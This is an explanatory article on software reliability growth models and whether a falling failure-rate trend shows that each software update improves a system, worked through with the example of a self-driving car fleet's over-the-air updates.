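# Reliability growth trends and whether they show that every software update is an improvement

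## What a reliability growth trend is, and what steady improvement would mean

Reliability growth is the decline in a system's failure rate as its developers find and correct its defects. Software engineers have modelled it since the early 1970s, mainly to estimate how much more testing a program needs and how dependable it will be when testing stops. A growth trend describes a whole series of corrections, and whether it also shows that each one helped is a separate question. That question is pressing where software controls something dangerous and changes often.

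Cars are now in that position. Manufacturers update their software wirelessly, or "over the air", and BMW reports having delivered such updates to more than 10 million vehicles, according to *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026). The running example here is a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator releases a new software version every few weeks.

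### Faults, failures and rates

A failure is an event in which the car does something it should not do, such as driving into a closed lane. A fault is the defect in the software that causes it. Lyu makes the same distinction in the *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996), where a failure is something wrong that a user notices and a fault is its identified or suspected cause. A fault can remain in the code for years without causing a failure if the car never meets the conditions that trigger it.

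A failure mode is one distinct kind of failure. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles over a single failure mode. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that cars in San Francisco and Phoenix drove into closed freeway zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* added that the cars had passed ramp-closure signs before entering.

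The failure rate is the expected number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted. A car's failure rate might be 8 failures per million miles. Ten failures in a month mean little without knowing how far the fleet drove. Calendar time is a poor measure of exposure because a parked car can't make driving errors, such as entering a closed lane. Miles are the natural unit for cars, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds task-hours and tool calls for other AI systems. It does not treat a count without exposure as a rate.

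Software failures can be described with rates and probabilities mostly because the situations a car meets vary by chance. Software does not wear out, and as the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) points out, a program that receives exactly the same inputs produces the same result each time. Engineers call the mix of situations, with their frequencies, the operational profile. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats it as a probability distribution over driving scenarios. In the paper's worked example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of a city's driving in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer, so the same car on the same streets can have two different failure rates in one year.

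In symbols, if situation *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the miles, and the software fails at rate *r*ᵢ in that situation, the overall failure rate is

*r* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

So the single number that an operator tracks from version to version is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs.

### The cycle of fixing and the records it leaves

When a car fails, the operator records the event, and engineers trace the fault behind it, then write, test and release a correction. The fleet keeps driving until it runs into the next fault. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes the same loop for ordinary programs and calls the result reliability growth. One reason to expect growth is that faults triggered by many situations tend to cause failures early, so engineers find them early, and the faults that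 remain generally cause failures less often.

Waymo (2023) reported a small real example. Very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace had caused its cars a temporary problem, and when engineers evaluated the scenario with a newer release, they found that the car could drive through that level of fog. This is good evidence about how the newer release handles fog, but it doesn't show how that release compared with the old one in other situations.

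Corrections sometimes go wrong. A reliability manual from SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, warns hardware engineers never to assume that a change will be wholly effective. The new design may have its own weaknesses, and the stress that broke the old part may now pass to a neighbouring part that the old one had protected by failing first. The National Research Council writes that reliability growth during software development is often not monotonic, because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. Lyu adds that reliability can also fall without a bad fix, when the way people use the software changes abruptly.

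Failure data are recorded either as the gaps between successive failures or as the number of failures per period, along with the exposure in each period. Lyu prints the same run of 24 failures both ways. The gaps begin with 0.5, 1.2 and 2.8 hours and end with 5.2, 7.2 and 10.7 hours. The counts for nine successive eight-hour periods are 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

Both forms of the data show reliability growth, with 11 failures in the first 24 hours and 3 in the last 24. Yet the fourth period has the most failures. Perhaps someone released a bad fix around hour 24. Chance is an equally good explanation, since with numbers this small a jump from 3 to 5 isn't unusual even while the underlying rate is falling. The tables don't record when anyone changed the program, so they can't show which explanation is right.

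Gaps between failures convert easily into counts, but converting counts into gaps requires assumptions because a count does not show when in the period each failure happened. Lyu's solution is to spread the failures over the period evenly or at random. For a fleet, monthly counts with monthly mileage are often the practical form, but one month's count can mix failures from two or three software versions. Bombarda and colleagues note that owners may be free to decline an update, and even where they are not, a release seldom falls on the first of the month. To learn about a particular update, an operator has to log the software version for every failure and every mile.

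### Three claims about improvement

Suppose the records are perfect and the operator knows the true failure rate of each version. "The software keeps getting better" could still mean any of three things:

1. The failure rate falls over the series as a whole. This is a growth trend.
2. No update raises the overall failure rate. This is monotonic improvement.
3. No update makes any single situation or failure mode worse.

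Each claim is stronger than the one before. If no update raises the failure rate in any situation, the overall rate, which is a weighted average across situations, cannot rise as long as the operational profile stays the same. If the overall rate never rises, one update that lowers it is enough to make it fall over the series. Neither inference works in reverse, because the overall rate can fall over the series even if some updates raise it, and an update can lower the overall rate while making failures more frequent in some situations.

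Six versions of the fleet's software are enough to show the gap between a growth trend and monotonic improvement:

| Version | Failures per million miles | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 7 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 |

The failure rate drops by 70% from the first version to the last, but two of the five updates raised it, one by about 14% and the other by 20%. While version 5 was on the road, the cars failed more often than they had with the previous version, yet the operator could truthfully have told passengers that the failure rate was down 40% since the start.

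This use of the term is consistent with *Software Reliability Trend Analyses*, which uses a property called subadditivity to distinguish reliability growth over an interval from a local change in trend. Roughly, a series shows growth over an interval if the first stretch of use, whatever its length, has at least as many expected failures as any later stretch of the same length. If each of the six versions drives a million miles, the series meets this condition. The first million miles bring 10 expected failures, and no later million brings more than 8. The first two million bring 17, and no later two million bring more than 15. The same holds for longer stretches. The series shows growth despite the two bad updates because the definition is designed to allow for them.

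The step from monotonic improvement to the third claim is harder to see, because a single failure rate averages over different driving conditions. The update from version 3 to version 4 cut the rate from 8 to 5 failures per million miles. Suppose that construction zones make up 1% of the fleet's miles. Version 3 failed 200 times per million miles in those zones and 6 times per million elsewhere, which averages to about 8. Version 4 fails 300 times per million miles in construction zones and twice per million elsewhere, which averages to about 5. The update lowered the fleet's overall failure rate but raised its rate in construction zones by 50%.

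If the operator expands into a city with heavy freeway construction, where construction zones account for 10% of the miles, version 3 would fail about 25 times per million miles and version 4 about 32 times. The update lowered the failure rate in the first city, but with these figures it raises the rate wherever construction zones exceed roughly 4% of the miles. Monotonic improvement is therefore always relative to an operational profile. An update that makes no situation worse will not raise the rate under any profile made up of those situations, which is why the third claim is so valuable to anyone who does not know exactly where the cars will drive next.

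It is also very demanding, and more so the more finely one divides the situations. If each case counts as its own situation, the claim is that the new version gets nothing wrong that the old version got right. Failure modes need the same scrutiny, since within one situation an update may replace a frequent nuisance, such as braking hard for a plastic bag, with a rarer and more dangerous error. Bombarda and colleagues mention a Jeep update that led vehicles to lose drive power and a Tesla update that often disabled the Autopilot driver-assistance system. Either could have happened while the maker's overall failure rate was falling.

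### Why the current version is the one that counts

Parts of a self-driving car are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The usual way to fix such a component is to retrain it. Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair like any other, but they warn that when a system updates itself, an update can make it worse at things it could already do.

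The person who has to judge the result works with a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, has nearly the same wording but requires the system to be "acceptably safe", which encourages the assessor to name a failure rate and argue that the system stays below it.

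The system in question is whichever version the cars are running. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that evidence about an earlier configuration may no longer apply when a model or a tool changes. Even under a less strict standard, pooled figures can misrepresent the current version. If a seventh version were added to the table and failed 12 times per million miles, the average over all seven versions, with equal mileage, would be only a little above 7.

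Extrapolating the trend does worse than averaging. A straight line through the first six rates, extended to version 7, predicts about 2.4 failures per million miles, a fifth of the true figure. Someone who trusts the line would expect the first failure after some 400,000 miles, but on average it comes after about 83,000. Growth models fit more careful curves, but their only information about the newest version also comes from its own record, which is empty on release day. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make this their main objection to using trends as safety evidence in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They write that a growth trend does not imply that every update is an improvement, and that the only prediction that matters for current safety is the one made after the latest change. If that change has sharply raised the failure rate, the forecast stays the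 same until failures start to occur.

Zhao and colleagues accept the use of trends for planning road tests, where a wrong forecast wastes time and money. For a safety decision, they would want a separate, empirically sound argument that every update makes the car more reliable in terms of hazardous failures. They describe such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible".

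## What growth models assume about each fix or update

Zhao and colleagues found no sound argument that every update makes a car more reliable, though many growth models assume this. To estimate the failure rate of a version with no record of its own, a model needs a rule that relates that version to earlier ones. Under some rules a fix always lowers the failure rate, and under others it does so only on average. Some models do not represent fixes at all.

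Most of these models date from the 1970s and 1980s and describe a program under test, whose programmers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A "fix" here is a change aimed at a single fault. A fleet update may include dozens of fixes along with new features, and few of the models have a term for such an update.

### Models in which every fix helps

Jelinski and Moranda published their model in 1972, and Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, considers it probably the earliest one designed specifically for software. The program starts life with *N* faults, each causing failures at the same rate *φ*. When a fault causes a failure, the programmers remove it at once and completely. After *i* − 1 fixes, *N* − *i* + 1 faults remain, so the failure rate in the run-up to failure number *i* is

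*λ*ᵢ = *φ*(*N* − *i* + 1)

With ten faults and *φ* = 1 failure per million miles, the failure rate starts at 10 per million miles, and each fix lowers it by 1.

The analyst knows neither *N* nor *φ* and estimates both from the gaps between failures. According to Abdel-Ghaly, the best estimate of *N* is finite only if a straight line fitted to the successive gaps slopes upwards. Otherwise the best fit has infinitely many faults, each with a vanishingly small rate, so removing one makes no difference and the overall rate stays constant. No choice of *N* and *φ* makes the rate go up, so even if the software steadily gets worse and the gaps shorten, the analyst gets the result that the fixes had no effect.

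It is hard to believe that every fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, as the Jelinski-Moranda model assumes. Littlewood and Sofer point out in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model* that even when a programmer has certainly removed a fault, they don't know whether it was large or small. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures sooner, so early fixes should lower the failure rate more than later ones. If the failure rate falls along a curve like this, a straight line fitted to it will tend to end up too low. Littlewood and Sofer use this to explain why the model was too optimistic on almost every data set they tried.

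Littlewood's own model, from 1981, gives the faults unequal rates. Each rate comes from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with shape *α* and scale parameter *β*. A fault that has caused no failure in *τ* hours of use is probably a small one, and its expected rate has dropped from *α*/*β* to *α*/(*β* + *τ*). For the whole program the rate after *i* − 1 fixes is

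(*N* − *i* + 1) × *α*/(*β* + *τ*)

A program with eight faults, *α* = 1 and *β* = 100 hours starts at 0.08 failures per hour. After 300 hours and six fixes, two faults remain and the rate is 2/400, or 0.005 per hour. If every fix had lowered the rate by the same amount, it would be 0.02. The actual figure is a quarter of that because the remaining faults are ones that cause failures less often. Part of the decline happens between fixes, when the code doesn't change but the assessor's estimate falls as failure-free hours accumulate. In the model, each fix improves the program itself by an unknown amount that is always greater than zero.

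### Fixes that fail, and fixes that add faults

Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, notes that programmers' attempts to fix a fault may not remove it and commonly introduce new ones.

Goel and Okumoto built a model for fixes that leave the fault in place. If each attempt works with probability *p*, the programmers have removed *p*(*i* − 1) faults on average after *i* − 1 attempts, and the failure rate is

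*λ*ᵢ = *φ*(*N* − *p*(*i* − 1))

Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, labels *p* the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only if *p* is the probability that a fix succeeds. Setting *p* = 1 gives the Jelinski-Moranda formula, and setting *p* = 0 keeps the failure rate at its initial value. Each attempted fix either lowers the rate by *φ* or leaves it unchanged. The model is more realistic than Jelinski-Moranda because it allows for programmers' failed fixes, but it still excludes updates that make the software less reliable.

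To represent a fix that adds a fault, a growth model needs a third outcome. In *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006) simulate programs in which a fix lowers the number of faults by one with probability *p*, leaves it unchanged with probability *q*, or raises it by one with probability *r*. They cite earlier work suggesting that programmers put back most of the faults customers run into while correcting faults found in testing. They therefore argue that models that assume instant and perfect fixes tend to underestimate both the remaining faults and the failure rate.

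If the probability *p* that a fix removes a fault is larger than the probability *r* that it adds one, the failure rate falls on average, and the average curve can be identical to that of a model without harmful fixes. Suppose a program has 50 faults, each causing 0.2 failures per million miles, for a total of 10. One team's fixes remove a fault 80% of the time and otherwise do nothing. A second team's fixes remove a fault 85% of the time, do nothing 10% of the time and add a fault 5% of the time. Both teams remove a net 0.8 faults per attempt on average, so after 20 attempts both programs have an expected 34 faults and an expected failure rate of 6.8 per million miles. The first team's fixes never raise the rate, but the chance that at least one of the second team's 20 fixes does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since both teams have the same average curve, a good fit to it is not evidence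 that the failure rate never rose.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, counts failures instead of tracking the failure rate. If each attempt to fix a fault works with probability *p*, the fault causes 1/*p* failures on average before it is removed, so *N* faults cause at most *N*/*p* failures on average over the life of the fleet. In his aviation example, *p* is only 0.1, mainly because investigators have to reconstruct in-flight incidents from recorded data, so one dangerous fault leads to an expected ten dangerous failures. This total does not depend on the fault's failure rate if the operator grounds the fleet after each failure until the repair attempt ends.

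This result is useful to anyone worried about bad updates because it limits the damage a single fault can do. But Bishop assumes that repairs add no new faults. He acknowledges that they sometimes do, and suggests that a new fault in the same section of code can count as the old one with a lower *p*. That covers a botched repair to the construction-zone software, but not an update that breaks something else. If an operator releases 26 updates a year and each adds 0.1 dangerous faults on average, then with *p* = 0.1 the limit grows by 26 failures every year.

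### Littlewood and Verrall's model

The best-known model in which a fix can backfire does not count faults at all. Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, describe the program through its successive periods of failure-free working and add a rule for what the programmer does at each failure. Abdel-Ghaly sets the model out in full:

1. While the program runs towards failure number *i*, it has a constant failure rate Λᵢ. The chance that it runs for more than *t* hours without failing is therefore *e* to the power −Λᵢ*t*.
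2. Nobody knows Λᵢ. It comes from a gamma distribution with shape *α* and scale parameter *ψ*(*i*), whose density at a rate *λ* is proportional to *λ*^(*α*−1) × *e*^(−*ψ*(*i*)*λ*).
3. At each fix *i* goes up by one and the program gets a new rate from the new distribution, independently of its earlier rates.

The scale parameter *ψ*(*i*) multiplies *λ* in the exponent, so a larger *ψ* makes high failure rates less likely. The average rate is *α*/*ψ*(*i*). A common choice is *ψ*(*i*) = *β*₁ + *β*₂*i*, and the analyst estimates both constants from the data. The model describes reliability growth if *ψ* rises with *i* and decay if it falls. Littlewood and Sofer recommend such a model for records that show no growth, such as one where the Jelinski-Moranda estimate of *N* stayed infinite for the first 150 failures.

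Growth here means that the distribution shifts towards lower rates, though an individual fix can still raise the rate. If *α* = 2 and *ψ* rises from 10 to 11 at a fix, the average rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.18 failures per hour, but the actual rate may have risen.

The old rate is *X*/10 and the new rate is *Y*/11, where *X* and *Y* are independent gamma variables with shape 2 and scale 1. The new rate is higher when *Y*/11 is greater than *X*/10, or equivalently when *X*/(*X* + *Y*) is less than 10/21. For shape 2, the probability that this fraction is less than *x* is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. At *x* = 10/21, this gives 0.46 as the probability that the new rate is higher.

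So the fix has almost an even chance of making the program worse, even though the program in the model is getting better overall. If *ψ* keeps rising by one at each fix, the average failure rate halves after ten fixes, from 0.2 to 0.1 per hour. Yet on average 4.7 of those ten fixes raise the rate, and there is a 26% chance that the program has a higher failure rate after all ten than it had at the start. For a single fix to have only a 5% chance of being harmful, it would have to cut the average rate by about 84%.

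The 0.46 follows from the model's assumptions and does not estimate how often real fixes do harm. It depends heavily on the shape parameter. With *α* = 200, and *ψ* rising from 1,000 to 1,100 so that the averages stay the same, the chance drops to about 0.17. The 0.46 also depends on successive rates being independent, which is the model's least realistic assumption. A real fix usually leaves most of the code unchanged, so a program that failed rarely before the fix will probably fail rarely afterwards.

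Independence also has the strange effect that a good run by the old version can make the fix look harmful, because that run doesn't count towards the new version's estimate. Suppose the old version, with *α* = 2 and *ψ* = 10, runs for 15 hours before failing, when the expected time was 10. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lowers its expected failure rate from 0.2 to 0.12 per hour. The new version has no record, so its expected failure rate starts at 0.18. Given that history, the chance that the fix made the program worse is about 64%.

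The model is also little help in finding the fixes that did harm. Each version runs only until its first failure, and one time between failures is far too little data to estimate a rate from. The analyst can estimate *α* and the path of *ψ* from the whole series, but the failure rate for a new version on its first day is then *α*/*ψ*(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of failures so far, and this figure comes entirely from the trend. A related model by Keiller and Littlewood varies the shape parameter instead of the scale parameter and has the same limitation.

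### Smooth curves with no fixes in them

Another large group of models treats failures as a Poisson process, in which the number of failures in any stretch of use is random but its expected value follows a fixed curve. The analyst chooses a formula for *m*(*t*), the expected number of failures by time *t*, and the failure rate *λ*(*t*) is the slope of that curve. The formulas in Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, in *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, include these:

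| Model | Expected failures by time *t* | Failure rate at time *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | *N*(1 − *e*^(−*bt*)) | *Nb* *e*^(−*bt*) |
| Musa-Okumoto | ln(*λ*₀*θt* + 1)/*θ* | *λ*₀/(*λ*₀*θt* + 1) |
| Duane | *at*^*b* | *abt*^(*b*−1) |
| Delayed S-shaped | *N*(1 − (1 + *bt*)*e*^(−*bt*)) | *Nb*²*t* *e*^(−*bt*) |

In the Goel-Okumoto model, *N* is the number of failures the program would eventually produce and *b* determines how quickly they appear. With *N* = 100 and *b* = 0.1 per million miles, the failure rate starts at 10 per million miles and falls to 6.1 after 5 million miles. That rate is the same whether the fleet has had 30 or 50 failures and fixes by then. The analyst would re-estimate *N* and *b* from the record, but the new curve would also be smooth.

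Abdel-Ghaly explains how the Goel-Okumoto model, in which fixing a fault leaves the rate unchanged, is closely related to the Jelinski-Moranda model. If the starting number of faults in the Jelinski-Moranda model is a Poisson random number, the result is the Goel-Okumoto curve. Finding and removing a fault leaves one fewer in the program, but it also suggests that the program had more faults to begin with. For a Poisson number these two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the steady decline in the rate with use.

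The Musa-Okumoto curve falls quickly at first and then more slowly. *λ*₀ is the initial failure rate, and *θ* sets how much each expected failure reduces the current rate. With *λ*₀ = 10 failures per million miles and *θ* = 0.02, each expected failure lowers the rate by about 2%, and the rate falls to 5 per million miles after 5 million miles.

Some of the curves can rise. Duane's rises if *b* is greater than 1, but a single value of *b* covers the whole history, so the curve can't rise in one period and fall in another. The delayed S-shaped curve rises and then falls. Its designers gave it this shape to allow for the delay between detecting a fault and reporting it, so the early rise doesn't show whether a fix did harm.

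None of the four models has a variable for a release. If the operator releases a new version at 5 million miles, the Goel-Okumoto rate is 6.1 both just before and just after the release, whatever the new version contains. The National Research Council concludes that Poisson models often give poor inferences about software in development, and poor rules for managing it, because real reliability growth is often not monotonic.

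### Models with a step for each release

A few models do have such a variable. The survey by Gokhale and colleagues describes a geometric model in which Moranda let faults accumulate until a fatal one occurred, after which the programmers removed the whole group. The failure rate after *i* − 1 such rounds is

*λ*ᵢ = *Dk*^(*i*−1)

where *D* is the initial rate and *k* lies between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the rate by the same fraction, so a round can be useless (*k* = 1) but never harmful.

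Tian gives a formula from Cleanroom, a way of developing software in increments and certifying it with randomly chosen tests. After *c* changes, the mean time to failure is *MR*^*c*, where *M* is the initial mean time to failure and *R* is an "effective ratio" for a change. *R* can be less than 1, but the formula uses the same value for every change.

The six fleet versions had true failure rates of 10, 7, 8, 5, 6 and 3 per million miles. A curve that matches the first and last versions has *R* = 1.27, which means that each update on the curve lengthens the average distance between failures by 27%. The corresponding failure rates are 10, 7.9, 6.2, 4.9, 3.8 and 3 per million miles. The curve therefore shows version 3 as an improvement on version 2, although the true failure rate rose from 7 to 8.

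Giving each release its own multiplier would solve that problem, but a new release has no failures from which to estimate one. The analyst would have to use a value from earlier releases, which means relying on the trend again. The 2006 simulation by Gokhale and colleagues is closer to real practice because it can delay fixes until a set number of faults are waiting. It can also let fixes add faults, but the user has to supply the probability that they do.

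Littlewood and Sofer warn that all growth models assume some uniformity in how a program improves. One of the data sets they examined, collected by the software engineer John Musa, shows significant growth over the whole record but no significant growth in either half. They suspect a sudden improvement in the middle, although Musa recalled nothing in the testing that would explain it. Littlewood and Sofer would not normally expect a model to perform well across a known abrupt change, such as the integration of new code. Every substantial release to a fleet could be such a change.

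### Why perfect fixes produce a falling curve

Many of these models turn out to be versions of a single one. Miller (1986), in *Exponential order statistic models of software reliability growth*, showed that the Jelinski-Moranda, Goel-Okumoto, Littlewood, Musa-Okumoto and power-law models are all special cases of one construction. (The power-law model is Duane's curve.)

The construction starts from a set of independent faults, each with its own constant failure rate. Programmers remove a fault completely the first time it causes a failure. A fault with rate *λ* is still in the program after *t* hours with probability *e*^(−*λt*), and while it is there it adds *λ* to the failure rate. On average, then, it contributes *λe*^(−*λt*), and the expected failure rate of the program is the sum over all its faults:

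*r*(*t*) = *λ*₁*e*^(−*λ*₁*t*) + *λ*₂*e*^(−*λ*₂*t*) + …

Each term shrinks as *t* grows, so the sum can only fall, and it falls more and more slowly. Suppose a program has three faults with rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per hour. It starts at 0.111 failures per hour. After 100 hours the expected rate is about 0.0046, nearly all of it from the two smaller faults, and after 1,000 hours it is about 0.0004, nearly all from the smallest.

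Mathematicians call a curve of this kind completely monotone. It is positive, its slope is negative, the slope of its slope is positive, and the signs keep alternating forever. According to Miller's progress report *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (1991), a program's failure rate follows such a curve if people use the software in a random way that does not change over time and programmers fix every fault immediately and perfectly. Conversely, virtually any completely monotone curve can be the failure rate of some program that meets these conditions.

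Under these conditions a fix only removes a fault, so all three claims about improvement hold, even the strictest, that no update makes any situation worse. Perfect fixes therefore produce a falling curve, but imperfect fixes can produce one too, as they did on average for the team that added a fault in 5% of its fixes.

Sofer and Miller use the result to estimate failure rates. They take the raw rates from the data and find the closest series that is completely monotone up to a chosen level of detail. The simplest version requires only that the rate never rises. Applied to the fleet's six true rates, with equal weights, that version gives 10, 7.5, 7.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 3, so the two updates that made the cars worse appear to have changed nothing.

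The same requirement limits the forecast. Sofer and Miller prove that every permitted extrapolation lies between a highest and a lowest curve, and in the simplest case the highest curve is a flat line at the latest rate. The most pessimistic forecast for version 7 is therefore 3 failures per million miles, and a rate of 12 is outside the permitted range.

This is sensible if the conditions hold, since a rise in the raw rates must then be due to chance, and smoothing it away improves the estimate. With a real update there are at least three ways for them not to hold:

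- The update may bring new faults. A new feature adds code that nobody has used in service, and retraining a learned component can alter its behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with the failure that prompted it.
- The update may change how people use the system. If it lets the cars drive on freeways, the mix of situations shifts on the day of release, and faults that hardly mattered on city streets may start to cause frequent failures.
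- Removing one fault may expose another. The survey by Gokhale and colleagues includes a model for programs in which testers cannot detect some faults until programmers have removed others. A car that wrongly stops at every traffic cone never gets far enough to choose the wrong lane behind the cones. Once engineers correct the stopping, the other fault begins to cause failures, even though the update added no fault.

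### A worst-case bound, and why it does not cover a new fault

The expression *λe*^(−*λt*) also leads to a bound on the failure rate, which Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) published in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. The fault that adds most to the failure rate at time *t* has neither a very high rate nor a very low one. A fault with a very high rate has almost certainly caused a failure by then, and the programmers have removed it, while one with a very low rate is probably still there but adds little.

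To find it, differentiate *λe*^(−*λt*) with respect to *λ*. The result, (1 − *λt*)*e*^(−*λt*), is zero when *λ* = 1/*t*. At that rate the fault contributes 1/(*et*), where *e* is about 2.718, and no other rate gives a larger contribution. Adding up the worst cases for *N* faults gives

expected failure rate after time *t* ≤ *N*/(*et*)

For 10 faults and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is 10/2,718, or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. Another 1,000 hours of use would halve the bound.

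Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, point out that the theory does not use observed failures. It does need a prior estimate of *N*, and the bound is invalid if more than *N* faults turn up. Bishop and Bloomfield also allow for poor diagnosis. If a fault causes *d* failures on average before the programmers correct it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(*et*), so with *d* = 10 the bound in the example rises to 0.037 per hour.

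The bound applies to an average over many possible histories, and a particular program can exceed it. Suppose all ten faults have the worst possible rate for 1,000 hours of use, 0.001 per hour. Each has a 37% chance of remaining after that time, so on average 3.7 faults remain and the program's average failure rate is 0.0037 per hour. But four or more faults remain in slightly more than half of such programs, and their true failure rate is 0.004 per hour or higher.

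For an update, the main difficulty is the meaning of *t*, the time during which a fault could have caused a failure and so been removed. A fault introduced by an update at hour 1,000 has had no such time. After *s* further hours its own bound is 1/(*es*), which grows without limit as *s* approaches zero. Counting it as an eleventh fault and leaving *t* at 1,000 would give a low bound of 0.0040 per hour, but only by treating the new fault as if it had already been tested for 1,000 hours.

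The correct bound adds the two parts:

| Hours since the update | Bound for the 10 old faults | Bound for 1 new fault | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0037 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.0036 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0004 | 0.0022 |

One hour after the update, the bound for a single new fault is about 100 times the bound for all the old faults combined. It takes 100 hours of use for the new fault's bound to fall to the level of the whole program's bound at the time of the update. If an update replaces so much of the program that none of the old faults' history applies, the whole bound has to be calculated again from zero hours of use.

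A large fleet gets through those hours quickly, since a thousand cars on the road accumulate 100 hours of driving in six minutes. However, the theory assumes a stable mix of situations, and six minutes around noon include no night driving and perhaps no fog. The bound also assumes that programmers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If engineers take three weeks to prepare the next release, the fleet keeps accumulating hours during that time, but a fault that has already caused a failure stays in the cars.

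### Which models assume monotonic improvement

The models differ most clearly in what they allow a single fix or update to do to the program's failure rate:

| Model | Effect of one fix or update | Can it raise the rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | Lowers it by *φ* | No |
| Littlewood (1981) | Lowers it by an unknown amount | No |
| Goel-Okumoto, imperfect debugging | Lowers it by *φ* or leaves it unchanged | No |
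| Moranda, geometric | Multiplies it by *k*, at most 1 | No |
| Fixes that can add faults | Lowers it, leaves it unchanged or raises it | Yes |
| Littlewood-Verrall | Replaces it with a new random rate | Yes |
| Cleanroom | Divides it by *R*, one ratio for all changes | Only if every change does |
| Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto, Duane and S-shaped curves | Has no separate effect | Not represented |

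The first four models assume monotonic improvement, so fitting one of them to data cannot provide evidence for it. The Bishop-Bloomfield bound and Sofer and Miller's method make the same assumption. Littlewood-Verrall and the models in which fixes can add faults assume improvement only on average, and only when the analyst's estimates or chosen probabilities imply it. The Cleanroom formula is also best read as an average, because it summarises all the changes in a single ratio.

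The smooth Poisson curves are harder to classify by what they assume about each fix. Miller's result shows that perfect fixes can produce the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves, and textbooks often derive them that way. But an analyst can fit the same curves without assuming that fixes are perfect, and then the curves imply nothing about individual updates.

In Tian's summary of the usual assumptions, reliability growth is assured if programmers introduce no new faults. In practice, he expects only that they introduce fewer faults than they remove. Over many updates that is usually enough to produce a growth trend, but any one update may still have added more faults than it removed.

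## How a falling failure rate can conceal a worse update

An operator has no data from a new version on release day. Even after collecting months of data on a worse version, the operator can still see the fleet's failure rate fall, because that single rate combines minor and severe failures, easy and hard roads, and often different software versions.

### The forecast on release day

Suppose the engineers have two candidates for version 7. One would fail 2 times per million miles and the other 12 times. A growth model gives the same forecast whichever candidate they release. Zhao and colleagues think this objection to trends is valid for all systems, and stronger for driverless cars because so much of their behaviour is learned.

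In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli fit a trend to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six successive versions. A straight line through the logarithms of these probabilities gives 0.000063 for the next version, about a twelfth of the last measured value. This prediction comes before anyone has run the new version, even though none of the last three fixes had even halved the failure probability.

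The first miles after a release can make the error worse. At 12 failures per million miles, the bad candidate has a 55% chance of driving its first 50,000 miles without a failure. In a model such as Littlewood's, failure-free use lowers the estimated failure rate, so those miles would count as further evidence of growth.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) concluded that a growth model's past accuracy cannot give high confidence in the forecast it makes after the latest change. They reached this conclusion after fitting eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo data, comparing each model's forecasts with what happened next, and correcting for its systematic errors. The data included 528 disengagements, events in which a human driver takes over from the car. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next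 disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

Suppose 50 updates in a row have followed the trend, and each had the same independent chance of being bad. Even if that chance were almost 6%, a run of 50 with no bad updates would happen one time in twenty. An operator with 26 releases a year could therefore have a perfect record so far and still expect one or two bad updates a year.

A bad update can also reduce reliability far more than a typical good one improves it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call the potential loss of reliability from a bad fix "unbounded". In their data from tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 896 to 1,054 units of execution time between the 120th and 130th failures, or about 1.6% per fix. A single new fault that caused failures as often as the whole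 program did would halve the estimate to 527, a level the program had passed more than 40 fixes earlier.

### Severe failures among minor ones

Suppose an update cuts the rate of minor failures, such as needlessly hard braking, from 100 to 50 per million miles. It also raises the rate of severe failures, such as running a red light, from 0.1 to 1. The total falls from 100.1 to 51, so the operator sees a 49% improvement even though severe failures are now ten times as frequent.

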